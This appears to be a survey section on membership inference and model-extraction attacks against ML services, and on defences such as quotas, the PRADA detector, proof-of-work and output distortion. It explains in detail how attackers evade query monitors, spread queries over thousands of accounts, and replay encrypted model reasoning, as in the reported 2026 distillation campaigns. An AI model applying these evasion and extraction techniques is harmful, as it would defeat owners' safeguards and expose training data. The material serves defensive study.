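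An attack can appear to work because the members it is tested on are older than the non-members. Researchers who don't know what a language model was trained on have often used texts from before its training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. Hayes and colleagues report that studies of this kind found AUCs of around 80%. Attacks do much worse when they have to distinguish members from non-members of the same period. In Duan and colleagues' tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, no attack had an AUC above 60% on any kind of text except computer code.

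An attack model could learn that messages about the 2024 tax year were not in the training data of a spam filter trained in 2023. It would classify those messages correctly without using the filter's output.

Market data can mislead in the same way. In the previous section's forecasting example, the errors had twice the standard deviation on days outside the training data, and a simple threshold flagged 83% of members but also 50% of non-members. Suppose instead that the forecaster had trained on none of these days, but the days labelled as members came from a calm year and those labelled as non-members from a volatile one. If the errors had the same two standard deviations, the test would give the same results and would appear to detect membership.

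One way to check a membership inference result is to train a classifier to separate the supposed members from the non-members without querying the target model. If it succeeds, the attack's success may have nothing to do with membership. The model's owner can avoid this problem by setting aside non-members before training, chosen at random from the same period as the members. This is harder with price data, because the input for a day left out of training may contain most of the same past prices as the inputs for the days on either side.

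Outsiders can try to narrow the time gap between members and non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes one attempt, in which Meeus and colleagues compared scientific papers from the month before a language model's cutoff with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. But a developer whose model has a February 2023 cutoff may have collected some sources earlier. If it had downloaded the papers a year earlier, every supposed member would be a non-member. The method also gives no evidence about older papers, which are more likely to have been copied elsewhere and memorised.

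### Can a test prove that a model trained on someone's data?

Zhang and colleagues argue that an ordinary membership test cannot prove to a judge that a company used a particular work. To be convincing, the accuser would have to show that the test rarely accuses a model that was not trained on the work. For a work x and a training set D, the false-positive rate is

FPR = Pr(the test accuses f), where f is a model trained on D without x.

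The probability is over repeated training runs, which can produce different models. To measure it, the accuser would have to train the model many times without x. For a commercial language model, the accuser doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and even one run would cost too much.

Testing one finished model on many other works doesn't show how often the test would be wrong about a particular work, x. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that never trained on x and has a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, but always has a loss of 1 on other new works. A test that accuses the model whenever the loss is below 0.5 is wrong about x half the time, but makes no mistakes when the accuser tries it on the other works.

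Another proposal, by Maini and colleagues, is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. If the model fits the published version much better, the accuser could claim that the model was trained on that version. But the published version may fit better because it is better written, or because it influenced other texts in the training data. A model trained on reviews and fan pages would assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to an alternative name for the hero, even if its developers had removed every copy of the books.

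Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks also often label a non-member as a member if it closely resembles one. They imagine an auditor telling a court that a company had used sensitive data illegally, and the company replying that the test makes many mistakes on similar records. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error with language models. When they changed a few words in a member, the attacks confidently labelled the new version a non-member, although it still contained nearly all the same information. So testing one exact record may not tell a person whether their information was used.

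*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes outsiders' accusations from the privacy tests a company runs on its own model. Zhang and colleagues' objection does not apply to those tests, because the company knows the training data and can retrain the model. An outsider could retrain a small spam filter, but would have to guess which other emails its owner had used, and the estimated false-positive rate would depend on that guess.

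### Planting evidence before training

Zhang and colleagues accept tests that use a canary, a meaningless record chosen at random and inserted into the data before a developer collects it. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, it could measure how well the model predicts the real number compared with all the others it might have chosen. If X is the set of possible canaries, and the newspaper accuses the model only when the real one ranks among the top k, then

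FPR ≤ k / |X|.

If the model did not train on the number, the number's rank is random. With 1,000 possible canaries, the real one then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The newspaper doesn't need to retrain the model or know anything else about its training data.

The random choice must not affect any other training data, so the newspaper should hide the number where readers are unlikely to see and repeat it. Someone could test a spam filter the same way by putting a random code in an email. But if the filter ignores words outside its vocabulary, it will give the email the same score whatever the code is, so the test will provide no evidence. Canaries also can't help with records that a developer has already collected.

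Watermarking works in a similar way. The owner uses a secret random key to favour certain words throughout a text, then checks whether the model favours them too. Zhang and colleagues report that this check can detect the watermark with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carries it.

They also accept as evidence long passages that a model reproduces word for word. If there are U equally plausible continuations and the accuser tries P prompts, the chance of producing the right one by luck is at most about P/U. For a long, distinctive passage, U is enormous. But for many members, the model would never produce such evidence. LiRA's 1,000 strongest guesses included 713 members, and Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of them with a meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A spam filter that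 returns only a score cannot provide this kind of evidence, because it does not output text.

### Does copying the model help an attacker recover training data?

Copying can reveal training records directly if the model stores them as parameters. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with kernel logistic regression, which scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples. The score for class i is

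tᵢ = Σᵣ αᵢᵣ K(x, xᵣ) + βᵢ,

where xᵣ is a stored example, K measures how similar it is to the input x, αᵢᵣ is its weight for that class, and βᵢ is a constant. The model converts these scores into probabilities with softmax. The stored examples are among the unknowns that the attacker solves for.

Tramèr and colleagues built a model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits. Solving 50,000 equations for 1,490 unknowns gave recognisable versions of them. A second model stored all 1,257 of its training images, but the attacker's copy had room for only ten. The recovered images looked like averages of the digits in each class, so the attack revealed what a typical training image looked like but not the individual images. None of the commercial services they examined offered this type of model at the time.

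Their face-recognition attack, described earlier, produced likenesses of people rather than the training photographs themselves. Querying the target model directly took about 20,600 queries per face. Copying the model first took 41,216 queries, but the same copy could be used for every face. Copying therefore takes twice as many queries for one face, about the same number for two, and about a twentieth as many for all 40 people.

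Copying the model first would save few queries in most membership tests that use confidence scores, because these tests already take only a few queries per record. A copy could save more when the target returns only labels. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used up to 10,000 queries to test one record, while Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 on average to copy a linear two-class model from its labels. An attacker could use the copy to calculate any email's distance from the decision boundary, even if the copy's weights are all too large or too small by the same factor, and so test any number of emails without querying the filter again. But a linear model with few features and plenty of training data usually fits its training records only slightly better than new ones, so there may be little for the attacker to detect.

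Neural networks can memorise more, but a rough copy may not preserve the evidence of it. In the earlier LiRA example, an email's average logit was 4 in filters trained with it and 2 in filters trained without it, or confidences of about 0.98 and 0.88. An error of 0.1 in the copy's score for that email can hide the difference. The copy can still agree with the target on every label, so matching labels don't show that a copy is good enough for membership inference.

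## Does limiting queries stop an attacker?

Query limits can make copying a model slow and expensive, but they do little to stop attacks that need few queries. An attacker with thousands of accounts can also get around most limits. Services mainly limit queries by capping or charging for them, restricting the inputs they accept, looking for suspicious patterns, or checking who their customers are.

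### Quotas and prices

A quota has to be high enough for honest customers. A company whose 500 employees each receive 40 emails a day needs to query its spam filter 20,000 times a day. The table compares that quota, and a stricter one of 1,000 a day, with the number of queries that various attacks need. The three rows on image classifiers use results from *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022). The other figures come from attacks described earlier.

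| What the attacker wants | Queries | Time at 1,000 a day | Time at 20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of one record, from scores | 1 to 18 | 1 day | 1 day |
| Copy of a linear model, from scores | 41 | 1 day | 1 day |
| Copy of a linear model, from labels | 2,050 | 3 days | 1 day |
| Copy of BigML's Bitcoin tree | 7,390 | 8 days | 1 day |
| Copy of an image classifier, using similar images | 8,000 | 8 days | 1 day |
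| Membership of one record, from labels | 10,000 | 10 days | 1 day |
| Copy of an image classifier, using other photographs | 30,000 | 30 days | 2 days |
| Exact weights of a network with 100,480 parameters | 3 million | 8 years | 150 days |
| Copy of an image classifier, using generated images | 20 million | 55 years | 3 years |
| Most weights of a network with eight hidden layers | 296 million | 810 years | 41 years |

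The larger quota does not protect linear models or small trees, but it does protect a neural network if the attacker wants the exact weights or has no suitable inputs. Using images like those in the training data, Dziedzic and colleagues needed only 8,000 queries to make a copy with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the target. A copy made with generated images reached 87.2% after 20 million queries.

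Lowering the quota doesn't help much with linear models either, because an accurate copy doesn't take many more queries than a rough one. According to *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), copying a linear classifier with d features to within an error of ε takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes only about 50% more queries.

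Charging per query has the same problem. At Google's 2016 minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, 41 queries cost about two cents. To make them cost $1,000, Google would have to charge about $24 a query, and the company with 500 employees would pay almost half a million dollars a day to filter its mail. The 2016 price would be a serious obstacle only to attacks that need many millions of queries.

A quota barely slows membership inference when the filter returns confidence scores. An attacker who needs one query per email can still test 1,000 emails a day under a limit of 1,000 queries a day. A quota matters more if the filter returns only labels, because a test that takes 10,000 queries would need ten days for each email at the same limit.

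Slowing queries can protect a stock predictor more than charging for them, because a copied trading signal may lose most of its value while the attacker is still collecting answers.

### Restricting the inputs

A service can also refuse the kinds of input that make an attack efficient. For example, refusing inputs with blank features would lengthen the attack on BigML's Bitcoin tree from 8 days to 32 under a quota of 1,000 queries a day. Honest customers would then have to fill any gaps in their data before asking for a prediction.

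A price service that accepts only a ticker symbol restricts queries much more, because customers can't ask about imaginary shares. But they also can't ask how a forecast would change if trading volume doubled, which some of them may be paying to learn.

Another option is to reject inputs that look unlike the training data. *D-ADD* (2025) describes a simple version that scores how familiar each input is to the model and treats unfamiliar ones as malicious. In a spam filter, this would block random strings of words, but also some new scams, which customers need the filter to judge. It wouldn't stop an attacker who has ordinary emails to send.

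Limiting queries to realistic inputs doesn't stop most membership tests either, because the record being tested is usually realistic. The ticker-only service is an exception, because the attacker can't submit data from a past day.

### Detecting an attack from the distances between queries

A series of queries may look suspicious even when each query looks harmless. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector that examines how each customer's queries relate to one another. They started from the premise that distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution. They expected the distances between an honest customer's inputs to follow a similar pattern, unlike those between an attacker's synthetic inputs.

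PRADA runs the following steps on each customer's queries:

1. Find the distance from the new input to the nearest earlier input that received the same label. For images, this is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixels.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Compute the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W, which measures how closely the remaining distances fit a normal distribution.
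4. Raise an alarm if W is below a chosen threshold.

The statistic is

W = (Σᵢ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the aᵢ are constants derived from the normal distribution. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit.

Papernot and colleagues' attack shows why this can work. It generated new queries by changing each pixel of an old image by a tenth of the pixel's full range. For an image with 784 pixels, the distance between the new image and the old one is about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Many synthetic images are therefore almost the same distance from an earlier query, which produces a spike in the distances where a normal distribution would have a smooth curve.

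Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for road signs. The last three columns of the table show how many queries each attack had made when PRADA detected it. Juuti and colleagues designed the third attack, which took larger steps than Papernot and colleagues' attack.

| Model and threshold | False alarms | Tramèr and colleagues' line search | Papernot and colleagues' attack | Attack with larger steps |
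|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 |
| Road signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed |
| Road signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched to synthetic inputs. On the digits, for example, Papernot and colleagues' attack began with 100 real images, and PRADA detected it after 20 synthetic ones. PRADA detected the line-search attack only after 5,000 queries because those queries were random images, which it classifies as normal.

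The higher threshold for road signs caught the third attack but also raised many false alarms for honest users. A self-driving car photographs the same sign several times as it approaches, so its queries come in clusters of similar images, which triggered the alarms. The 0.1% in the table excludes these alarms, and even that rate may be too high for a busy customer. Juuti and colleagues counted false alarms per block of 50 queries, so a customer with 20,000 queries a day would send 400 blocks and trigger an alarm every two or three days if the rate stayed the same.

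PRADA would be too late to stop an attacker from copying the simplest models. It can't flag an attack until it has recorded more than 100 distances between queries, and Tramèr and colleagues copied their logistic regressions with 41 queries on average. A membership test that uses one query would also finish before PRADA could flag it.

### Queries that look normal

An attacker can hide synthetic queries among others that make the distances between queries look normal again. Juuti and colleagues found that this took 3 to 10 extra queries for each one the attacker wanted to make. On the digits model, 1,600 attack queries needed 14,274 extra ones. So PRADA can make an attack harder or more expensive even when it doesn't detect it, provided the service also limits queries or charges for them.

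Some attacks avoid detection without any extra queries. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that the PRADA detector flagged none of 300,000 synthetic digit images produced by a method that needs no real data. The paper attributes this to how the method generates images from normally distributed noise, and adds that PRADA responded too slowly for a commercial service to use.

An even simpler way to avoid detection is to query with real data. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that PRADA doesn't extend to attacks that use only natural inputs, such as *Knockoff Nets*, which queried the target with ordinary photographs. A rival who sends a spam filter a year of real email looks like an ordinary customer.

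A detector designed for one type of model can use more specific evidence. Path-finding on a decision tree requires many queries close to the tree's thresholds, because each binary search ends there. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes a detector that places a margin around each threshold and tracks how often a customer's queries fall inside it. The ratio it monitors never rose above 0.2 for honest queries. Even when the attacker added 40 cover queries for every attack query, the defence prevented extraction of the whole tree, because the attacker didn't know in advance where the margins were. This result doesn't apply to an attacker who trains a copy on real records, because those need not cluster around the thresholds.

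### Making customers do work for their answers

Dziedzic and colleagues' defence leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before receiving each one. The puzzles get harder, and so take more computing time, as the customer's queries reveal more about the model.

The puzzle is to find a string of characters that, when added to a string from the server, produces a hash beginning with k zeros in binary. A hash is a fixed-length number that a standard function computes from any text. The fastest known way to find a suitable string is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution by computing one hash.

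To decide how hard to make the puzzle, the owner trains many separate models, called teachers, on the training data (250 in the tests on digits) and lets them vote on each query. A query has a low privacy cost if nearly all the teachers agree, because the answer then reveals little about any particular part of the data, and a high one if the vote is split. The server adds up each customer's privacy costs and compares the total with that expected from an honest customer after the same number of queries. If the difference is x, the server sets the puzzle to take a time of aˣ. In the experiments a was 1.0075, so the time doubles with about every 93 units of x.

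The table shows how long it took to obtain the answers, with and without puzzles, and the accuracy of a copy trained on them.

| Target | Inputs sent | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Real digits, honest customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Digits | Real digits, attacker | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
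| Digits | Other photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Digits | Generated images | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% |
| Small photographs | Similar photographs, attacker | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Small photographs | Other photographs | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Small photographs | Generated images | 20 million | 4 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

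On these two targets, the puzzles slowed attackers who used unrelated photographs by a factor of more than 100. They hardly slowed honest customers or the attackers with the right kind of images, who made the best copies. The defence can't tell those attackers from customers because both send the same inputs. The first row shows that an honest customer's 10,000 answers are enough to train a copy with 98.4% accuracy.

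The delays also look less impressive in hours than as multiples. An attacker might gladly leave a computer running for six hours to avoid collecting and labelling thousands of images. A membership test that needs only one query faces almost no delay, because the customer has no earlier queries that would lengthen it.

Splitting the queries among accounts weakens the defence, because the difficulty depends on each account's running total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest basing the difficulty on each query alone, so that opening more accounts would not lower it. They left testing this to future work.

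### Queries that no efficient monitor can interpret

*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed that for some types of model, including decision trees, an attacker can choose queries that reveal nothing useful to anyone watching, even someone who sees every query and answer. This is a more general obstacle than PRADA's failures, which a better detector might fix.

A parity function is the easiest way to see the idea. It takes a string of bits and returns 1 if an odd number of certain secret positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the secret positions are the first and third of three, and the attacker wants the answer for 100 without asking for it. The attacker already knows that a random string, 011, gives the answer 1. To mask 100, the attacker adds the random string to it bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, then sends the result, 111, and gets the answer 0. Parities add in the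 same way as the strings, so the answer for 100 must be 0 + 1 = 1.

A monitor that had seen 011 earlier could remove the mask. The attacker therefore builds each mask from a secret combination of many earlier random queries and flips a few of its bits. To recover the original query, the monitor would have to solve learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The attacker knows the combination, so it can undo most of the mask's effect. The flipped bits make some answers wrong, but the attacker can correct for this by combining many answers. Canetti and Karchmer used the same kind of mask to learn decision trees.

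The formal guarantee is that an efficient program, given only random inputs and their correct labels, could produce a convincing imitation of the whole exchange. The attack therefore looks to the monitor just like a customer asking about random inputs. If a model is easy to learn from random inputs, the attacker can send random queries and doesn't need to mask them.

The result assumes that LPN is hard and, for decision trees, that it is hard in a stronger, "sub-exponential" sense. It also assumes that the inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and that the attacker can send any of them. The attack takes polynomial time, which can still be far too long in practice. The assumption about inputs matters most for a spam filter, whose honest customers don't send random combinations of words. The owner can still block gibberish under the theorem, but can't distinguish the attacker from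 people who have a legitimate reason to send it.

Canetti and Karchmer conclude that their result raises concerns about defences that monitor queries. Karchmer returned to the limits of such defences in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) considers an attacker who divides the queries among several servers. Its method, which works for a broad class of functions, limits what the servers can learn about the function even if all but one of them share what they have seen. An owner who runs the same model through several cloud companies would need records from all of them.

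### Thousands of accounts

An attacker can get around a per-account quota by using many accounts. In 2026, US companies and government agencies accused Chinese AI developers of using thousands of accounts to collect training data from American language models. If the accusations are accurate, these campaigns are the largest known test of per-account limits.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the traffic came through commercial services that resell access, and that new accounts replaced those it banned. One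 such service controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with those of unrelated customers.

In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September, OpenAI described an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, which customers don't normally see. It first observed activity in early July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests with a relevant pattern from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and said it had fully disrupted this cluster by 28 July.

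Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* also reports a September claim by Anthropic that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to it in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

Dividing the requests by the accounts shows how little each one had to do.

| Alleged activity | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
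| Three companies, reported by Anthropic in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Moonshot, ten days, reported by Anthropic in September | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56, or 6 a day |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's reasoning, two days | 16,000 | More than 4,000 | Less than 4 |

Some accounts probably sent far more than the average, and OpenAI's count covers only requests with the suspicious pattern. Even so, no quota paying customers would accept could have stopped traffic spread this thinly. To keep 24,000 accounts below a million exchanges in total, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to about 41 exchanges over its lifetime. PRADA's 100-query minimum would have excluded the average account in two of the three rows.

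### What the accusations establish

The US government made broader claims than either company. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies said Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models at software engineering and other tasks. They called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

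The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the dates are hard to reconcile. R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 could have contributed to a later update, but not to the original R1.

The agencies also said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot had denied in July that K3 came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said when asked at the time that it was "too early" to tell if Moonshot had also copied OpenAI's models. In September, OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether a single actor was behind all of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered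 no hard evidence for the attribution.

Anthropic says its evidence included matching internet addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and reports from other companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Outsiders can't check these records, and the accusers have interests of their own. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions on China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* says the US developers also face widespread accusations of training on other people's data without permission.

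A large number of requests also doesn't prove that the copying succeeded. OpenAI said that the attempts it counted were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. If resellers mixed in ordinary customers' requests, some of the traffic may have had nothing to do with training. In late October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) observed that the disclosures don't measure how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation. The figures are better evidence that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts than of what the attackers gained.

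### Linking accounts

By the time Anthropic had linked the 24,000 accounts it reported, they had made 16 million exchanges. A provider would have to link such accounts much earlier to prevent copying. Anthropic responded with tools to detect coordinated accounts and with stronger checks on educational, research and start-up accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These checks make each false account more expensive, but real students and small companies have to pass them too.

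NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. That might expose premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers, which the agencies say the Chinese companies bought in bulk, but it is less likely to expose an account that sends six requests a day. The agencies also recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records, because the accused companies spread requests across all three and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. Separately, they recommend altering the answers sent to suspected attackers.

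Some operators had taken encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to reveal it. OpenAI said its response included closing a route that let someone replay another user's encrypted reasoning. This restriction on inputs doesn't depend on identifying anyone, so it applies equally to one account and to 15,000. But it protects only the hidden reasoning, and a rival can still train a model on ordinary answers.

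The measures therefore differ in what they do and in whether extra accounts defeat them.

| Measure | Effect on copying | Effect on membership inference | Do extra accounts defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per query | Raises the cost, noticeably only for attacks with very many queries | Almost none | No, unless each account gets free queries |
| Quota per account | Delays attacks with many queries | Almost none if the service returns scores | Yes |
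| Restricted inputs | Blocks some attacks and makes others less efficient | Little, if the record is a permitted input | No |
| PRADA and similar detectors | Detect some synthetic queries | Almost none | Yes, unless the owner combines the accounts' histories |
| Proof of work | Raises the cost of queries unlike the training data | Almost none | Partly, if the difficulty depends on each account's history |
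| Identity checks | Make extra accounts more expensive and easier to link | Little, because one real account is enough | They are a way to prevent this |

Identity checks are most practical for a service with few customers. A firm that sells forecasts to 50 investment funds can sign a contract with each and notice if one starts requesting forecasts for shares that don't exist. A public webmail provider can't do this for everyone who opens a free mailbox.

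## Does rounding, withholding or distorting outputs stop an attacker?

Changing a model's answers can make the model harder to copy, but the mildest changes are the easiest to get around. Rounding or hiding the scores mostly forces the attacker to make more queries. Misleading scores can ruin a copy, but they also mislead customers who rely on them. Differential privacy, which changes how the owner trains the model, gives a mathematical guarantee against membership inference but doesn't prevent copying.

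### Rounding

An attacker who can send large inputs can make rounding errors negligible. The three-feature forecaster from earlier computes 0.10 + 0.25x₁ − 0.20x₂ + 0.05x₃. Suppose the service rounds each forecast to the nearest 0.1. The forecasts for (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are 0.10 and 0.15, which the service returns as 0.1 and 0.2, so the attacker estimates the third weight as 0.1, twice its true value. If the attacker sends (0, 0, 100) instead of (0, 0, 1), the service returns 5.1, and the estimate is (5.1 − 0.1)/100 = 0.05, which is correct. Rounding changes each forecast by at most 0.05, so the difference between two forecasts is wrong by at most 0.1, and dividing by 100 reduces the error to at most 0.001.

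Rounding therefore protects this model only if the service also limits the range of its inputs. Even then, the attacker can work out a weight by finding where the rounded forecast jumps. With the other features at 0, raising x₁ changes the rounded forecast from 0.1 to 0.2 at x₁ = 0.2, and from 0.2 to 0.3 at x₁ = 0.6. Between the two jumps, the true forecast rises by 0.1 while x₁ rises by 0.4, so the weight on x₁ is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If x₁ must lie between 0 and 1, a binary search takes about ten queries to find each jump to within 0.001.

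If a spam filter returns rounded probabilities, an attacker can learn more by choosing messages with probabilities near 0.50, where rounding affects the logit least. Rounding to two decimals can change a probability by up to 0.005. That changes the logit by at most about 0.02 near 0.50, but by more than 0.2 at 0.98.

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks on softmax models with rounded probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks that used only labels.

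Rounding confidence scores can do more to protect a classification tree, because leaves with the same label but different scores may become indistinguishable. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, though two were unaffected until the scores had only two decimals. Rounding the scores did not protect regression trees, because the forecast itself identifies the leaf. Rounding the forecasts would help only if it made different leaves look the same. In the earlier invented example, the tree's forecasts of +0.12, +0.31 and −0.08 would still be distinct after rounding to 0.1. Rounding to whole per cents would hide the leaves, but every forecast would then be zero.

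### Returning only the label

Hiding the scores stops equation solving, but an attacker can still copy a linear filter from its labels with about 50 times as many queries. Small neural networks are harder to copy this way. Using only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 108,200 queries to make copies that agreed with their targets on about 99.2% of test data. With scores, they needed an average of 5,410 queries for more than 99.9% agreement.

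Hiding the probabilities may do little to protect larger networks. In *Prediction Poisoning* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz copied image classifiers using 50,000 queries each, first with all the probabilities and then with only the top label. Hiding the probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for a classifier with ten classes and by 23.4 points, the largest drop, for a classifier of 200 bird species. One likely reason for the larger drop is that the probabilities for 200 species reveal which birds the model treats as similar, while a single label does not.

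*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) argues that omitting scores makes a service much less useful, and proposes returning misleading scores instead. The method leaves the top label unchanged but makes the probabilities of the other classes ambiguous.

### Distorting the scores to misdirect training

Random noise is an inefficient way to damage a copied model because much of it cancels out over thousands of examples. Orekondy and colleagues instead calculate which distortion would most harm an attacker's training.

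An attacker usually trains a neural network by gradient descent. For each answer, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the copy's parameters would improve its match to that answer fastest. If the service returns altered probabilities ỹ in place of the true ones y, the copy's parameters move in a different direction. The two directions are

u = Gᵀy and a = Gᵀỹ,

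where each row of G is the gradient of the logarithm of the copy's probability for one class. The defence chooses ỹ to maximise

‖a/‖a‖ − u/‖u‖‖²,

which increases with the angle between the two directions. The altered answer must still be a valid set of probabilities, and the total change Σₖ|yₖ − ỹₖ| must not exceed a budget b. The owner can also require that the top label stay the same.

The owner can't see the attacker's copy, so the defence computes G with a stand-in network. A network with fixed random weights worked best. The defence then considers each answer that gives one class a probability of 1, picks the one that would turn the gradient furthest, and mixes it with the true answer. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the most harmful answer is (0, 0, 1). With a budget of 0.36, the mixture is 80% true answer and 20% harmful answer, or (0.56, 0.16, 0.28), and the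 top label stays the same. With a budget of 0.9, the mixture is half and half, or (0.35, 0.10, 0.55), and the customer gets the wrong label.

| Target | Inputs the attacker used | Copy's accuracy, undefended | Copy's accuracy, defended | Accuracy the target lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Other images | 99.1% | 69.8% | Under 1 point |
| Digits | Synthetic images | 87.3% | 35.7% | Under 1 point |
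| Bird species | Other images | 65.1% | 41.9% | 2 points |

The last column understates the harm to anyone who uses the scores. To push the digit copy below 80% accuracy, the defence changed each set of probabilities by a total of 0.95 out of a possible 2. This moved 47.5 percentage points of probability from some classes to others, even though the top label was nearly always right.

The method can distort answers in fewer ways in a two-class filter, where it can only push the copy's score for a message up or down. All of the targets in these tests had at least ten classes.

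### Giving wrong answers to unusual queries

Distorting every answer affects both customers and attackers. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2020) proposes giving wrong answers only for inputs unlike the training data. This is meant to make the copy as inaccurate as possible while keeping the target's accuracy on ordinary inputs above a chosen level.

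The defence uses two models. The first, f, is the real one. The second, f̂, trains on the same data but learns to avoid the correct class, by minimising −ln(1 − f̂_y(x)), where f̂_y(x) is the probability it gives to the correct label y. The service returns

(1 − α)f(x) + αf̂(x), where α = 1/(1 + e^(1000(m − τ))),

m is the real model's highest probability, and τ is a threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes this almost an on-off switch. If τ is 0.9, a customer whose input scores 0.91 gets the real answer, and one whose input scores 0.89 gets the misleading answer.

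On a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the defence reduced the copy's accuracy to 14.3%, while prediction poisoning reduced it only to 63.6%. Both lowered the target's accuracy for honest users from 98.2% to about 91%. With gentler settings, the first defence lowered the target's accuracy by less than half a point and the copy's by up to 40%.

This defence, like the input restrictions described earlier, works only against an attacker who lacks realistic inputs. It also gives honest customers wrong answers about unusual messages.

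The defence also works badly on a linear spam filter. Suppose τ is 0.9 and the misleading model always reverses the verdict. The verdict then changes where the filter's logit is −2.2, 0 and 2.2. These three boundaries are parallel, so the attacker can recover the relative weights from any of them. Customers get the wrong verdict on every message between the outer two boundaries.

### Getting around the distortion

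An attacker's simplest response to distorted scores is to ignore them and train the copy on the top label. Orekondy and colleagues found that this could fully restore the copy's original performance against defences that preserve that label, including Lee and colleagues' method. The version of prediction poisoning that can change the label still lowered the copy's accuracy, but only by 9 percentage points. Against adaptive misinformation, training on labels did worse than training on the distorted probabilities when the attacker queried with other photographs, but sometimes did better with synthetic images.

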